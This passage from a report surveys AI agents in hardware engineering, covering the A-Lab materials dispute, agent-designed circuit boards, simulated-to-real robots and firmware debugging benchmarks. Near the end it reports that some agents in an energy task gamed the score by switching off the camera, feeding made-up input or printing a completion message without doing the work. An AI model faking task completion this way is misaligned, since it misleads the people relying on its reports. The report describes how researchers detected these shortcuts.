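People can also limit what an agent may do and then check its interpretation of the results. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes an agent that chose measurements within limits set by chemists, flagged failed experiments and ranked oxidants, the chemicals that drive a reaction. Its ranking matched a conventional script's, and chemists confirmed which experiments had failed. This is good evidence that the agent could interpret such data, though the chemists had already decided what the experiments would investigate.

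### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute over automated interpretation began before most of this work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where machine-learning software planned experiments, robots carried them out, and the software interpreted the results. Chemistry World reports that the team claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a 71% success rate, after 17 days of independent operation.

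The software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. Atoms arranged in a regular pattern scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing peaks that the software compared with those expected from the target compound. But different structures can produce similar peaks. For example, a target might contain two metals, each in its own fixed positions, while in a disordered version the metals share those positions at random. The strongest peaks may hardly change between the two, and only some weak ones disappear, so the versions are easy to confuse in a quick comparison. A mixture of two known compounds can also look like a single new one.

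In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's claimed successes and found that two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that the goal was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat, Ceder conceded that a human could fit the diffraction data better, but offered new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. That evidence didn't establish whether the products were the ordered or disordered versions, because both contain the same elements.

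Helix reports that the formal correction came in January 2026. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "novel" was supposed to mean new to their prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The title no longer contains the word. They also removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. After reanalysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

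The critics were evidently right that the data didn't show 41 materials new to science. It is less clear whether the A-Lab made the compounds it set out to make. The team still counts 36 successes, but Leeman and colleagues thought that most of the products were something other than the ordered targets. If the team's count is right, the lab made 63% of the 57 remaining targets. That would still be impressive for 17 days' work, but it would be evidence that the lab can make compounds, not that it discovered new ones.

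### Choosing the next test

With five bars tested and a bound of 33.2 MPa, an agent could propose a stronger plastic, a thicker wall or more tests. More tests are probably cheapest. If the average and spread stayed the same, testing seven bars instead of five would raise the bound to 34.5 MPa. But the agent should choose the number of bars in advance. If it adds one bar at a time and stops as soon as the bound passes 34 MPa, a weak plastic gets several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

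An agent can also propose sensible tests without learning anything from earlier ones. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Gupta and colleagues that checked for this. The researchers shuffled the results before showing them to the agents, and the agents still chose the same next experiments, so they must have been relying on what they already knew. An evaluator could do the same with the logger by swapping the measured strengths of several plastics and seeing whether the agent changes its choice. The agents in that experiment are old, but the check is easy to run and works with any model.

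*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares a language model with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that chooses tests by weighing promising conditions against uncertain ones. A robot mixed dyes to match a target colour in six campaigns of 48 tests each, without human help. The results suggest that the language model needs fewer tests than Bayesian optimisation, but six campaigns on such a simple problem are weak evidence about harder ones.

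Self-driving laboratories, in which software uses each result to choose the next experiment, often combine the two. MIT researchers built one such system, CRESt, which MIT News described in 2025. It draws on scientific literature, images and test results, and directs robots that make and test materials. The researchers explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests, which led to a catalyst with a record power density in a fuel cell that runs on formate salt. The catalyst is a much more substantial result than a matched colour, but CRESt also used Bayesian optimisation and human feedback, so we can't tell from the catalyst how good the language model's own choices were. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that schedulers, calibrated instruments and error handling supply much of a laboratory's autonomy.

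A test that should fail can also be useful. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), an agent grew thin films of a battery material in 18 autonomous experiments. The agent wrote down its current explanation of how temperature affects the crystals and tested conditions where it expected failure as well as success. It found that the crystals grew best between 650 and 690 °C. For the logger, an agent might pull bars at −30 °C to find out how close the plastic is to turning brittle at −20 °C.

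Agents often stop testing too soon. Five of the EmbodiedLab tasks ask for the best result the equipment allows, such as the bridge that carries the most weight, but agents measured at most one design in 80% of the runs. Clumsy handling explains much of this, since in 66% of the runs the agent never managed to measure a design of its own. It doesn't explain everything, because agents had more than a third of their budget left in about half of the unsuccessful runs they ended themselves.

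Few self-driving laboratories test mechanical strength. *AIMD-L* (Hufnagel, Addepalli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a metal's strength depends on its internal structure and the sample's size, and that preparing samples is slow and hard to automate. The paper's laboratory, at Johns Hopkins University, has six robot arms and a conveyor for up to 225 samples. A person or an AI agent can direct the laboratory, which measures hardness, X-ray diffraction and the effect of sudden impacts, mostly on metal and ceramic foils less than half a millimetre thick.

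*Scalable Thermoset Informatics Integrated with Autonomous Experimentation for On-Demand Discovery* describes a partly self-driving laboratory that runs tensile tests. It mixes resins, makes bars from them and pulls the bars to measure modulus, strength and stretch at break. A machine-learning algorithm, not a language-model agent, then recommends four resins for the next round.

Hur and Lee plan to test metals faster by estimating tensile strength from a quick hardness test and running a full tensile test only when the estimate is uncertain. They haven't reported results yet. They expect the estimate to work within one family of alloys, but not when hidden pores cause the break, because a hardness test presses on the surface and doesn't reveal them. Moulded plastic can have hidden voids too, so an agent that tested the logger's case only for hardness could miss the flaw most likely to crack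 it.

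## Building a device from the agent's design

After the parts have arrived and engineers have used tests to choose the plastic, the temperature logger still exists only as a folder of files. Once building starts, mistakes become slower and more expensive to fix. An engineer can correct a file in minutes, but a wrong track on a finished circuit board may mean ordering new boards and waiting two weeks.

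The engineer first exports the board as manufacturing files, which include a drawing of each copper layer, a list of holes to drill and a list of each part's position and orientation. The factory repeats the design-rule check with its own limits. If it needs at least 0.15 mm between tracks and the design leaves only 0.12 mm, some boards will come out with the tracks joined. Diode Computers, which assembles boards in Brooklyn, checks every design against the factory's rules before production. The engineer also has to confirm that each part is in stock in the right package, because suppliers often sell the same chip in several sizes and only one will fit the copper pads.

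The factory then etches the tracks out of copper, drills the holes and coats the board so that solder sticks only to the pads. To assemble the board, machines spread solder paste through a stencil and place the parts on it, and an oven melts the paste. A person usually adds any parts the oven would damage, such as the logger's cell.

Before powering the first board, a careful engineer checks for a short between power and ground. They then use a laboratory supply instead of the cell and limit the current to, say, 50 milliamperes, so that if two pins are touching, the voltage collapses and nothing burns. Once the voltages are right, the engineer loads the firmware and tests the sensor, the memory and the readout one at a time.

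A board that works on the bench still has to pass electrical, thermal and regulatory tests. Suppose the logger's cell supplies 3.0 volts, and the processor draws 25 milliamperes for a moment whenever it saves a reading and resets itself below 2.2 volts. At room temperature, the cell has an internal resistance of 10 ohms, so its voltage falls to

$$3.0 - 0.025 \times 10 = 2.75\ \text{V}$$

and the logger works. At −20 °C, the resistance might be 40 ohms. The voltage then falls to 2.0 volts and the logger resets. A capacitor beside the processor could supply the brief burst of current, but only if the layout has room for it. Regulatory tests can also send the engineer back to the layout, for instance when a laboratory finds that the tracks emit too much radio interference.

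### Three devices from short prompts

Anthropic's November 2026 study with Diode produced working prototypes. For each of the three devices, the team gave Claude Fable 5.2 a short prompt naming the type of device and its main requirements. The speakerphone prompt asked for a disc that plugs into a computer by USB-C and has microphones, a loudspeaker, Bluetooth and an on-board antenna. Diario TI reports that Diode's team added little beyond an occasional question and brief orders such as "clean up the schematic" or "continue". The model chose parts that US distributors could supply, and each board was ready to manufacture in less than a day.

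Diode assembled the boards and ran the firmware under Claude's direction. The engineers didn't have to correct any of the circuits. The speakerphone still worked after weeks of use, and the other two devices were also in good condition.

This is impressive, since a single wrong connection can make a board useless. But Anthropic and Diode have a commercial relationship and chose the devices themselves, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The prototypes also still had to pass validation and certification. As menow.fr points out, a device that switches on may still overheat in some uses, have a poor wireless link or vary from one copy to the next. The speakerphone's antenna, for example, still has to be tuned inside the finished case, because nearby plastic shifts the frequency at which an antenna works best.

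### Two layout decisions

According to Anthropic, the biggest improvement over models from a year earlier is in geometric problems, such as placing parts and routing the tracks between them. Older models put supporting parts too far from their chips or turned connectors the wrong way. Distance matters because a chip draws current in extremely short bursts, and a small capacitor usually has to be within a few millimetres of the chip to supply them.

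Fable 5.2 had to run several tracks beneath the speakerphone's touch controls, which sense a finger by its effect on the electric charge of a copper pad. Two tracks can't cross on the same layer without touching, so one normally has to pass through a hole to another layer and come back. Extra copper under a touch pad can weaken the signal from a finger or add noise to it. The model avoided the crossings by moving signals to different pins on two chips, so that all the tracks under the controls could run on a single layer.

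Many chips allow such a swap because software determines what most of their pins do, but the schematic, layout and firmware must all be changed to use the new pins. In a company where different people do these jobs, the person laying out the board would have to ask two colleagues before moving a signal. An agent that does all three jobs can make the change at once, although it can also forget to update one of the files.

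Fable 5.2's other decision was to begin with the tracks that carry fast signals, large currents or signals that noise could disturb. Each track blocks the way for later ones, and a detour does no harm to a button's track but makes a power track lose more voltage. In standard copper, a track 60 mm long and 0.2 mm wide has a resistance of about 0.15 ohms, so a loudspeaker that draws 1 ampere through it loses 0.15 volts. A direct track 20 mm long and 1 mm wide would lose only 0.01 volts, but it may not fit if the buttons' tracks are already there.

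Older models rarely changed a bad placement, even when it obviously left no way to finish the tracks. Over the previous year, Diode had used them to design many boards that were 95% complete but useless. On a board with 200 connections, 95% completion would leave ten missing.

### What the circuit board benchmarks measure

Diode also wrote PCB Gym, an internal test that Anthropic used to measure this progress. The test removes the layout from existing boards, and the model has to place the parts and run the tracks again. Fable 5 scored 25% and Fable 5.2 scored 69%. Anthropic didn't compare Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, the version in between, so the rise covers two releases. If the test gives partial credit, Diode's 95% boards would score highly despite being useless.

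EEBench covers more of an electrical engineer's work. Its makers ran it on GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI said the model could turn a schematic into a complete board in KiCad, a widely used design program. Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026) reports a score of 69.3%, plus or minus about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same, but GPT-6 Astra was cheaper and faster. Fable 5.2's score of about 69% comes from a different test, so the two scores don't show that GPT-6 Astra lays out boards as well as Fable 5.2.

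The developers of Atopile, a system for writing board designs as code, run EEBench. They intend Atopile largely for AI agents, so they stand to gain if engineers trust agents to design boards. But their own article concludes that engineers won't lose their jobs soon. Hackaday adds that a quick prototype is a much easier goal than a production board, which several engineers should check independently before anyone orders a large run.

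A benchmark can also test how a board would behave electrically. *EDA Bench* gives agents 35 tasks, based on public hardware projects, in which they reconstruct the boards in KiCad. It tests for boards that have valid files and a plausible layout but don't behave as the design requires. For example, a design-rule check would pass a logger board with two sensor wires swapped, because both tracks would still be wide enough and far enough apart.

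### OpenAI's voice-controlled device

On 3 November 2026, six days before Anthropic's study, OpenAI described a voice-controlled device for talking to Codex, its coding agent. Two employees had GPT-6 Astra design the device to test whether the model could do the work without people editing its designs directly. Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* reports that the model defined the requirements, designed the case and its internal supports, chose the parts, laid out the board and wrote the firmware. The design took less than a week, and a contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

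The design needed several rounds of revision before it could go into production, because the model hadn't consistently allowed for the manufacturer's limits, tolerances or assembly. Such errors are easy to miss on a screen, where every dimension is exact. Suppose the logger's lid has two screws 60 mm apart, and the board has matching holes. The moulder can hold the distance between the screws to within 0.2 mm, and the board factory can hold the distance between the holes to within 0.1 mm, so the mismatch can reach 0.3 mm. Screws 2.5 mm thick in 2.7 mm holes can absorb only 0.2 mm, so some of the 1,000 loggers won't fit together even though the design does on screen.

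It is unclear who made the revisions. Infobae's *OpenAI logra que GPT-6 y Astra diseñen un dispositivo funcional* (2026) says OpenAI's engineers made them, but it also mistakes GPT-6 Astra for two models, so it may be wrong about this too. If engineers did make them, the device shows that the model could produce a good first design without human edits, but not that it could fix the design after the manufacturer objected.

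The revisions don't prove that GPT-6 Astra is a worse designer than Fable 5.2. OpenAI had problems with manufacturing, tolerances and assembly, while Anthropic's claim that nothing needed correcting is about the circuits. Claude's cases were also designed for a 3D printer, which can produce a corrected case within hours.

Some evidence suggests that geometry was a weakness of GPT-6 Astra. It averaged 0.594 on BenchCAD 2.0, which tests how well models reconstruct parts and assemblies, while a newer, unreleased OpenAI model averaged 0.875. Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on BenchCAD 2.1, nearly twice Fable 5.1's score. Because the benchmark versions differ, the two companies' scores are only roughly comparable. Rebuilding a part from a drawing is also easier to check than choosing a tolerance that a particular factory can hold.

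### Other ways to divide the work

In other projects, the AI has had less of the job or less expert support. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Fable 5 progetta una PCB* describes a Reddit user who had Claude Fable 5 design a circuit board for a microcontroller, an e-ink display and four buttons. The user made no manual edits and didn't personally check the board, so the model had to solve every problem before production. It often chose the wrong parts and needed many revisions, but the finished board works. The model fees came to about €390, and five assembled boards cost €130.

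Such fees would add little to the cost of a simple product made in quantity, because the company pays for the design once. Spread over 1,000 loggers, €390 would add €0.39 to each, far less than the price of a sensor. The fees would matter more for a complicated board that needs dozens of revisions. TecnoAndroid, however, worries that they would be a serious problem on an industrial scale.

The company Quilter used its software only for the layout, but of a much larger machine. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* reports that an engineer drew the schematic, chose the parts and set the constraints for a Linux computer on two boards. The software then placed the parts and ran the tracks. Engineers spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the layout, compared with a quoted 428 hours for doing the job without AI. The computer started on the first attempt. The team then ran demanding software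 on it. Many early boards fail at this stage because their parts draw more current and get hotter than at start-up.

| Project | What people did | What the AI did | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three devices | Short prompts, assembly, testing | Specification, circuit, layout, case, firmware, parts list | None to the circuits |
| OpenAI's voice device | Set the task; a contract manufacturer built the prototypes | Requirements, parts, layout, case, firmware | Several rounds over manufacturing limits, tolerances and assembly |
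| The e-ink board | Detailed prompt, requests for changes | Circuit, layout, software | Many, often for wrong parts |
| Quilter's computer | Schematic, parts, constraints, clean-up | Layout | Minor adjustments |

### From simulated robots to real ones

Each of these projects produced only one or a few designs, so none can show how often a design that works in simulation also works in reality. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small robots at MIT. An agent is given 132 types of toy-like building parts, including gears, wheels and motors, and must get a robot across an obstacle such as a wall, a gap or a taut cord. The agent designs both the robot and a timed list of motor commands. The robot has no sensors, so it can't correct itself along the way.

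There are ten obstacles, each at three levels of difficulty. The agent can run 30 simulations. If no design has passed by then, it gets 30 more and may add a 3D-printed part that it designs itself. To pass, the robot must also succeed in simulation when it starts 1 mm to the side or 50 milliseconds late. The four agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, passed 98% of the tasks at the easiest level, 70% at the second and 48% at the hardest. Over the study, agents simulated 12,774 different designs.

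The team built 135 robots by hand, which took about 240 hours including repairs and testing. Some were for calibrating the simulator, and others were redesigns or robots meant to cross every obstacle. The main result comes from 86 robots that had passed in simulation. Of these, 57 (66%) crossed the real obstacle.

| Difficulty | Robots built after passing in simulation | Robots that crossed | Share |
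|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Level 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Level 3 | 19 | 8 | 42% |

Each robot got up to three tries and needed to cross only once, but luck seems to have made little difference. At the first two levels, 68% of individual tries succeeded. If every robot had had a 68% chance on each try, about 97% would have crossed at least once in three tries. Only 73% did, so most of the robots that failed must have had a lasting fault in their design or construction.

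Nehme and colleagues didn't build the designs that failed in simulation, so they can't say how many good robots the simulator rejected. It evidently rejected some, because when each of the four agents designed a single robot for all ten easy obstacles, two of the robots crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation. None of the four crossed more than six. The bumps require a high chassis and the cord requires a light one that hangs from above, and the agents didn't find a design that combined them.

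### Why the first robots failed

The 66% depends on a simulator that the team had already corrected using real failures. The team first set the simulator's friction, joint strength and motor power from public data about the parts. It built 15 robots that had passed in this first version of the simulator, and none of them crossed in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted away from each other.

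Claude Opus 5.5 then asked for simple measurements, including one of a pin that holds two beams at an angle by friction. In the simulator, the pin could resist a turning force of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the real one held only about 4.5. A robot arm could therefore hold up only about 9 grams at 50 mm from the pin, compared with 50 grams in the simulator. A design that relied on the pin to support a load between those two weights would have worked in the simulator but drooped when built.

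Other measurements showed how much leverage weakens a joint. A motor attached by two studs came off under a straight pull of about 214 grams. When the team attached a long brick by two studs and hung a weight 105 mm out, the joint peeled apart at 35 to 47 grams. The agent changed the simulator so that joints could release gradually, and added slipping gears, chains that skip teeth and a battery whose voltage falls under load. It kept a change only if the simulator then matched both the filmed runs the agent was learning from and other runs set aside as a check. The new version predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs correctly.

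The remaining failures often involved differences between individual robots. Some were slightly lopsided, some had gears that turned too stiffly, and some had a part that worked loose. A simulation of the exact design does not include these flaws. An agent can allow for them only by leaving a margin, as the designer of the logger's case does for shrinkage and variation in the mould.

### Redesigning from video

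At the first two levels, Nehme and colleagues gave each failed robot back to the agent that had designed it, with video of its attempts. The agent recorded where the real run differed from the simulation and whether the cause was the design, the simulator or the assembly. It could then make a small correction to its copy of the simulator, but only if the correction made the old design fail in simulation as it had in the video. The new design had to pass at least three of five simulations that randomly varied motor power, starting position and any uncertain physical values.

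In one case, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to cross a row of bumps, but a video of the built robot showed the wheels spinning against a ridge. In its simulation, the agent lowered the friction coefficient between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, which reduces the steepest slope the plastic can grip from about 21 degrees to 17. The simulated robot then got stuck too. The agent replaced the wheels with rotating legs driven by a worm gear, a screw-shaped gear that reduces speed to increase force, and the new robot crossed the bumps.

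After one round of redesign, the share of robots that crossed at these levels rose from 73% to 93%, as failures fell from 18 to 5. The video may not explain all of this improvement. The redesigns fixed 13 of the 18 failures, or 72%, which is almost the same as the original designs' success rate, so a second attempt without the video might also have fixed many of them. It would probably have fixed fewer, because the failures had occurred on obstacles that were hard to simulate or cross. The fairest test of the video's effect would return half of the failed designs with no information except that they had failed.

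Each agent also redesigned its robot for the same obstacle it had watched the robot fail on, so the 93% measures how well agents recover from a failure, not how often their next new design would work. This is still encouraging for the logger, because a company usually expects to build a second prototype. An agent that can learn from a film of the first one could save an engineer much of the work of explaining what went wrong.

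### People as the agent's hands

People handled the objects in all of these projects. Factories have long had machines that place parts on boards, and software that connects agents to such equipment is improving. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, released in August as a research preview, is meant to cut the time it takes to connect a model to a machine or instrument from weeks or months to hours or minutes. But a connection doesn't help with steps that a workshop has no machine for, such as threading a battery wire past a screw post or pressing a gear onto an axle without bending it.

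General-purpose robots may eventually do this work. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 everyday challenges for humanoid robots, including opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Systems that combine a language-model agent with a robot arm are less advanced, as the simulated school experiments showed. Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the company to demonstrate a humanoid robot in 2027 but thinks wider use will take a few years longer.

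Whether a project counts as end to end when people do the physical work depends on what one wants to know. A customer who receives 1,000 working loggers has no reason to care who soldered them, but someone evaluating the agent needs to know whether the people involved made any decisions. In RoboBuilder, people made almost no decisions. They built each robot from generated instructions, ran the agent's program unchanged and restored the robot to the original design when something broke. Diode's engineers had slightly more influence because they judged a schematic untidy and asked for a cleaner one. In Quilter's project, a person designed the whole circuit, so its success is evidence only about layout.

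A person building the device from the agent's instructions can still affect the result by making mistakes. Nehme and colleagues attribute some failures to assembly errors, but they built each design only once, so they can't measure how much the builder affected the results. An evaluator could have two people build the same design separately. If one copy works and the other doesn't, the agent's instructions may be unclear, or the design may leave too little margin for ordinary variation.

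Human labour can also hide a poor design, because people will assemble something even if it is needlessly complicated. The typical RoboBuilder design that passed used 114 pieces, about 2.6 times as many as the simplest robot that crossed the same obstacle. It took about 80 minutes to assemble, at 43 seconds per piece, and parts already in place obstructed about 20 of the pieces. Robots with fewer pieces were also more likely to cross the obstacle. No task gave credit for easy assembly, so the agents had no reason to aim for it.

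An extra hour of assembly hardly matters for a single prototype, but if each logger takes six minutes to finish by hand, the order of 1,000 takes 100 hours. A case that snaps shut instead of closing with four screws might save a minute per logger, or nearly 17 hours in all. An evaluator can test this by setting a limit on assembly time and timing somebody who has never seen the design as they build one.

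## Finding faults in hardware

A prototype can fail because of a fault that doesn't appear in any of its files, so an engineer has to find it on the board. They start by reproducing the fault, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a repair had worked or the fault had gone away by itself. They measure how the device behaves while it is failing and list the causes that could explain the measurements. They choose the next measurement by weighing how well it would distinguish between those causes against the effort and risk involved. When one cause is left, they change only one thing, since after two changes they wouldn't know which one mattered. To confirm the repair, they repeat the measurement that first revealed the fault and, where it's safe, reintroduce the fault to see whether the failure returns.

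Programmers work in much the same way but under easier conditions. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of people who debug analog circuits with AI help, notes that engineers can observe little of a finished chip and can't reliably repeat or fully control its behaviour. Circuit boards are also hard to observe, because an engineer can measure only where a probe reaches. *Inline Visualization and Manipulation of Real-Time Hardware Log* (2026) points out that measuring takes external instruments or extra test hardware in the circuit.

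*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether agents could build a circuit that behaved the same way as a hidden simulated one when they could only drive and read the hidden circuit's pins. They fully succeeded in 12.0% of trials, and in 14.8% when they also knew the circuit's purpose and what each pin did. Rebuilding a whole circuit is harder than finding one fault in a known design, so agents would probably succeed more often at debugging.

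Faults that come and go make it hard to confirm a repair. Suppose a logger resets at random, once every ten hours on average, and after a repair it runs for ten hours without a reset. An unrepaired logger would do the same with probability

$$e^{-10/10} \approx 0.37,$$

so the engineer has learned little. They would have to wait about 30 hours to bring that probability down to 5%.

Measuring can also alter the circuit. If the engineer puts a current meter in line with the logger's cell, the meter's most sensitive range may add 100 ohms to the cell's own 10 ohms. When the processor draws 25 milliamperes to save a reading, the voltage falls from 3.0 volts to

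$$3.0 - 0.025 \times (10 + 100) = 0.25\ \text{V},$$

and a healthy logger resets. Connecting a debugger can likewise keep some processors awake, which wastes current in the same way as the fault the engineer may be looking for.

A wrong step can also destroy the board. The ground clip on most oscilloscope probes is connected to earth. If a USB cable also earths the logger, attaching the clip to the supply instead of to ground causes a short circuit.

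### A logger that dies in ten days

Suppose a prototype that should run for a year on its 1,000 mAh cell dies after ten days. Its average current was

$$\frac{1000\ \text{mAh}}{10 \times 24\ \text{h}} \approx 4.2\ \text{mA},$$

more than 36 times the allowance of 0.114 mA. The engineer doesn't have to wait another ten days to reproduce the fault. If the logger draws about 4 mA from a fresh cell, the fault is still there.

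The table gives four possible causes, with invented probabilities and times.

| Possible cause | Probability | Test for this cause alone | Time | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The processor never sleeps | 45% | Load a program that only sleeps, then measure the current | 20 minutes | May erase evidence |
| The sensor or memory chip stays on | 25% | Lift the chip's supply pin off the board | 60 minutes | May break the pin |
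| A solder bridge lets current leak through a resistor | 20% | Inspect the board under a microscope | 30 minutes | Very low |
| The cell holds too little charge | 10% | Discharge another cell from the same batch | Days | Uses up a cell |

The best first step is instead to record the current for ten minutes with an instrument that adds very little resistance, because this test can separate several causes at once. If the average is about 0.1 mA, the board is fine and the cell is the likely cause. If the processor never sleeps, the current stays at about 4 mA except for bursts when it saves a reading. If the processor sleeps but something else wastes current, the trace steps up each time the processor wakes, then falls back to about 4 mA instead of nearly to zero.

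Only the last result leaves two causes, a chip that stays on or a solder bridge, and they have a combined probability of 45%. The engineer would then look for a bridge, because that is quicker and safer than lifting a pin. If there is no bridge, a chip must be staying on. The expected time to find the cause is

$$10 + 0.45 \times 30 = 23.5\ \text{minutes}.$$

Suppose the engineer instead tests the causes one at a time, beginning with the processor, then the bridge, then the chip. The expected time is

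$$20 + 0.55 \times 30 + 0.35 \times 60 = 57.5\ \text{minutes}.$$

An agent that goes straight to the most likely cause therefore takes more than twice as long on average. It may also destroy evidence. If the processor stays awake because of a rare memory error, loading a new program clears the error, and the logger works until the error happens again.

The calculation assumes that the tests are always right and that the fault is present during the recording. A processor might fail to sleep only in the cold, so if a recording looks normal, the engineer should repeat it in a freezer before blaming the cell. They should also save the complete first error and keep each firmware build with the output it produced, as the microcontroller maker Espressif advises. Otherwise they may compare a measurement from one version with the code of another.

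### Hardware description code

Researchers have tested agents on faults in the code that describes a chip, on firmware running on real or emulated boards, and on physical devices with instruments attached. Faults in a chip's code are the closest to ordinary software bugs. Engineers design digital chips in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks like a programming language but describes circuits that all operate at the same time. Other software turns this code into a layout of logic gates. Engineers can simulate the circuits before anyone manufactures the chip, so a wrong step wastes only time.

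In *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) built Phoenix-bench from such code in much the same way as SWE-bench was built. They searched 18,010 GitHub issues in 786 repositories for bug reports and requests that had led to a change in the hardware code. They kept 511 issues from 114 repositories, each with tests for the repair and for anything it might break.

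Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 38.6% of the issues, OpenAI's Codex 38.0%, Gemini CLI 37.4% and GitHub Copilot 32.7%. Zou and colleagues also found that four combinations of open-source agent and model scored 37 to 58 percentage points lower on Phoenix-bench than their published scores on SWE-bench Verified. One combination that used GPT-5.2 fell from 72.8% to 14.5%.

Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to how faults spread through a circuit. In an invented example, a chip's alarm never sounds above 127 degrees. The alarm module is correct, but another module passes it the temperature over seven wires instead of eight, so 130 arrives as 2. An agent that searches the code for "alarm" finds where the symptom appears and may start editing there. To find the cause, it has to trace the signal back through the modules. In 77% of Claude Code's failures, it either changed no hardware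 code or missed at least one file that the developers had changed.

The median fix in Phoenix-bench is also larger, at 63 lines in three files, compared with seven lines in one file in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code solved 53.9% of the issues that needed a single change in one hardware file and 29.8% of the most complex ones, so the size of the repairs probably explains part of the gap.

Telling agents which files to change hardly helped. With that list, Claude Code solved 120 issues it had previously failed but failed 113 it had previously solved. The log of the failed test helped far more. With the log and one chance to correct its work, Claude Code solved 84.0% of the issues. That figure overstates what the agent could do with an ordinary bug report, because the log came from the benchmark's own tests and often contained the values they expected. But an engineer with a failing test would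 have the same information.

Agents did much better on similar work in *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 repaired 70.7% of 417 bugs from six hardware projects, although it is older than the GPT-5.5 that Codex used on Phoenix-bench. It repaired more than 90% in three of the smaller projects and 64% in the largest. Cui and colleagues had the bug reports rewritten so that each contained everything the agent needed. Agents also had up to six hours and could run the project's own simulations. Low scores on Phoenix-bench may therefore depend as much on the quality of the bug reports and the available tests as on agents' ability to repair hardware code.

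### Firmware on emulated and real boards

Many firmware faults appear only when the program runs and its inputs change. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 598 firmware-writing tasks, using emulated boards with 41 kinds of sensors, displays and other parts. Some agents could only compile their program. Others could also run it and read its printed output, and a third group could change the sensor readings, press buttons and inspect the pins as well.

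When agents had only the compiler, 99.7% of the programs compiled, but a fifth of those failed the hidden tests. Letting agents read the printed text raised the overall pass rate only from 79.9% to 80.8%, because they broke nearly as many working programs as they repaired. Letting them control the inputs raised it to 89.1%.

One task used a sensor that measures either ultraviolet or visible light. The agent's program set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never switched to ultraviolet and the reading was always zero. Zero is also the normal reading indoors, so the agent saw nothing wrong when it could only watch the output. When it could also control the ultraviolet level, it set the level to 1,500, saw that the reading stayed at zero, and found the mistake. Similarly, an engineer who suspects the logger's temperature sensor should warm it with a finger and check that the reading rises,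 because a faulty sensor can still show a plausible temperature.

Zhao and colleagues examined 501 tasks that agents failed despite having full access. In 43.1% of them, the agent overlooked the bug even though its own test output had revealed it. In another 34.9%, the agent had tested only ordinary inputs.

An emulated board may behave differently from a real one, so the team also loaded 60 of the programs onto physical boards. The results matched the emulator's in 59 cases. The remaining program read only two of a compass chip's three axes. According to the datasheet, the chip then stops updating, as it did in the emulator, but the physical board had a clone that kept updating. A company that tested only that board could have shipped firmware that fails with the original chip.

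Li, Cheng and colleagues used real hardware for all 42 tasks in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*. Emulators make larger tests practical, but some leave out what matters for the logger. For example, *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) has five control tasks on one emulated chip and doesn't cover power management.

*Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues, 2026) tested power use on real boards. In two tasks, agents changed a camera board's firmware to use less energy or keep its peak current to 32 mA while still recognising objects. After each attempt, software loaded the firmware onto the board and an instrument recorded the current for 20 seconds. Other tasks limited the temperature of a board running a small language model. The table shows the share of attempts that produced valid firmware, averaged over six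 models.

| Task | Result and score only | With documentation | With documentation and detailed hardware feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit peak current | 15.9% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Reduce energy | 25.0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| Limit temperature at room temperature | 13.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Limit temperature on a warm surface | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Even the agents with the least information learned after each attempt whether the firmware had worked and how it had scored. The last column therefore measures the value of further details, such as when the current rose and what the board printed before it stopped. A board might hang after its clock speed changes or never wake from sleep, and an agent that sees only "failed" can't tell which happened.

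Zhang and colleagues also had agents shrink an object-recognition model to fit a chip with very little memory. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded without detailed feedback, but with it they produced more accurate versions than a human expert did. GPT-5.4 sometimes succeeded with documentation alone.

Some agents reduced power by switching off the camera, using made-up input or having the program print the completion message without finishing the job. A language model checked for these shortcuts, and the researchers confirmed its verdicts by hand.

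### Devices with instruments attached

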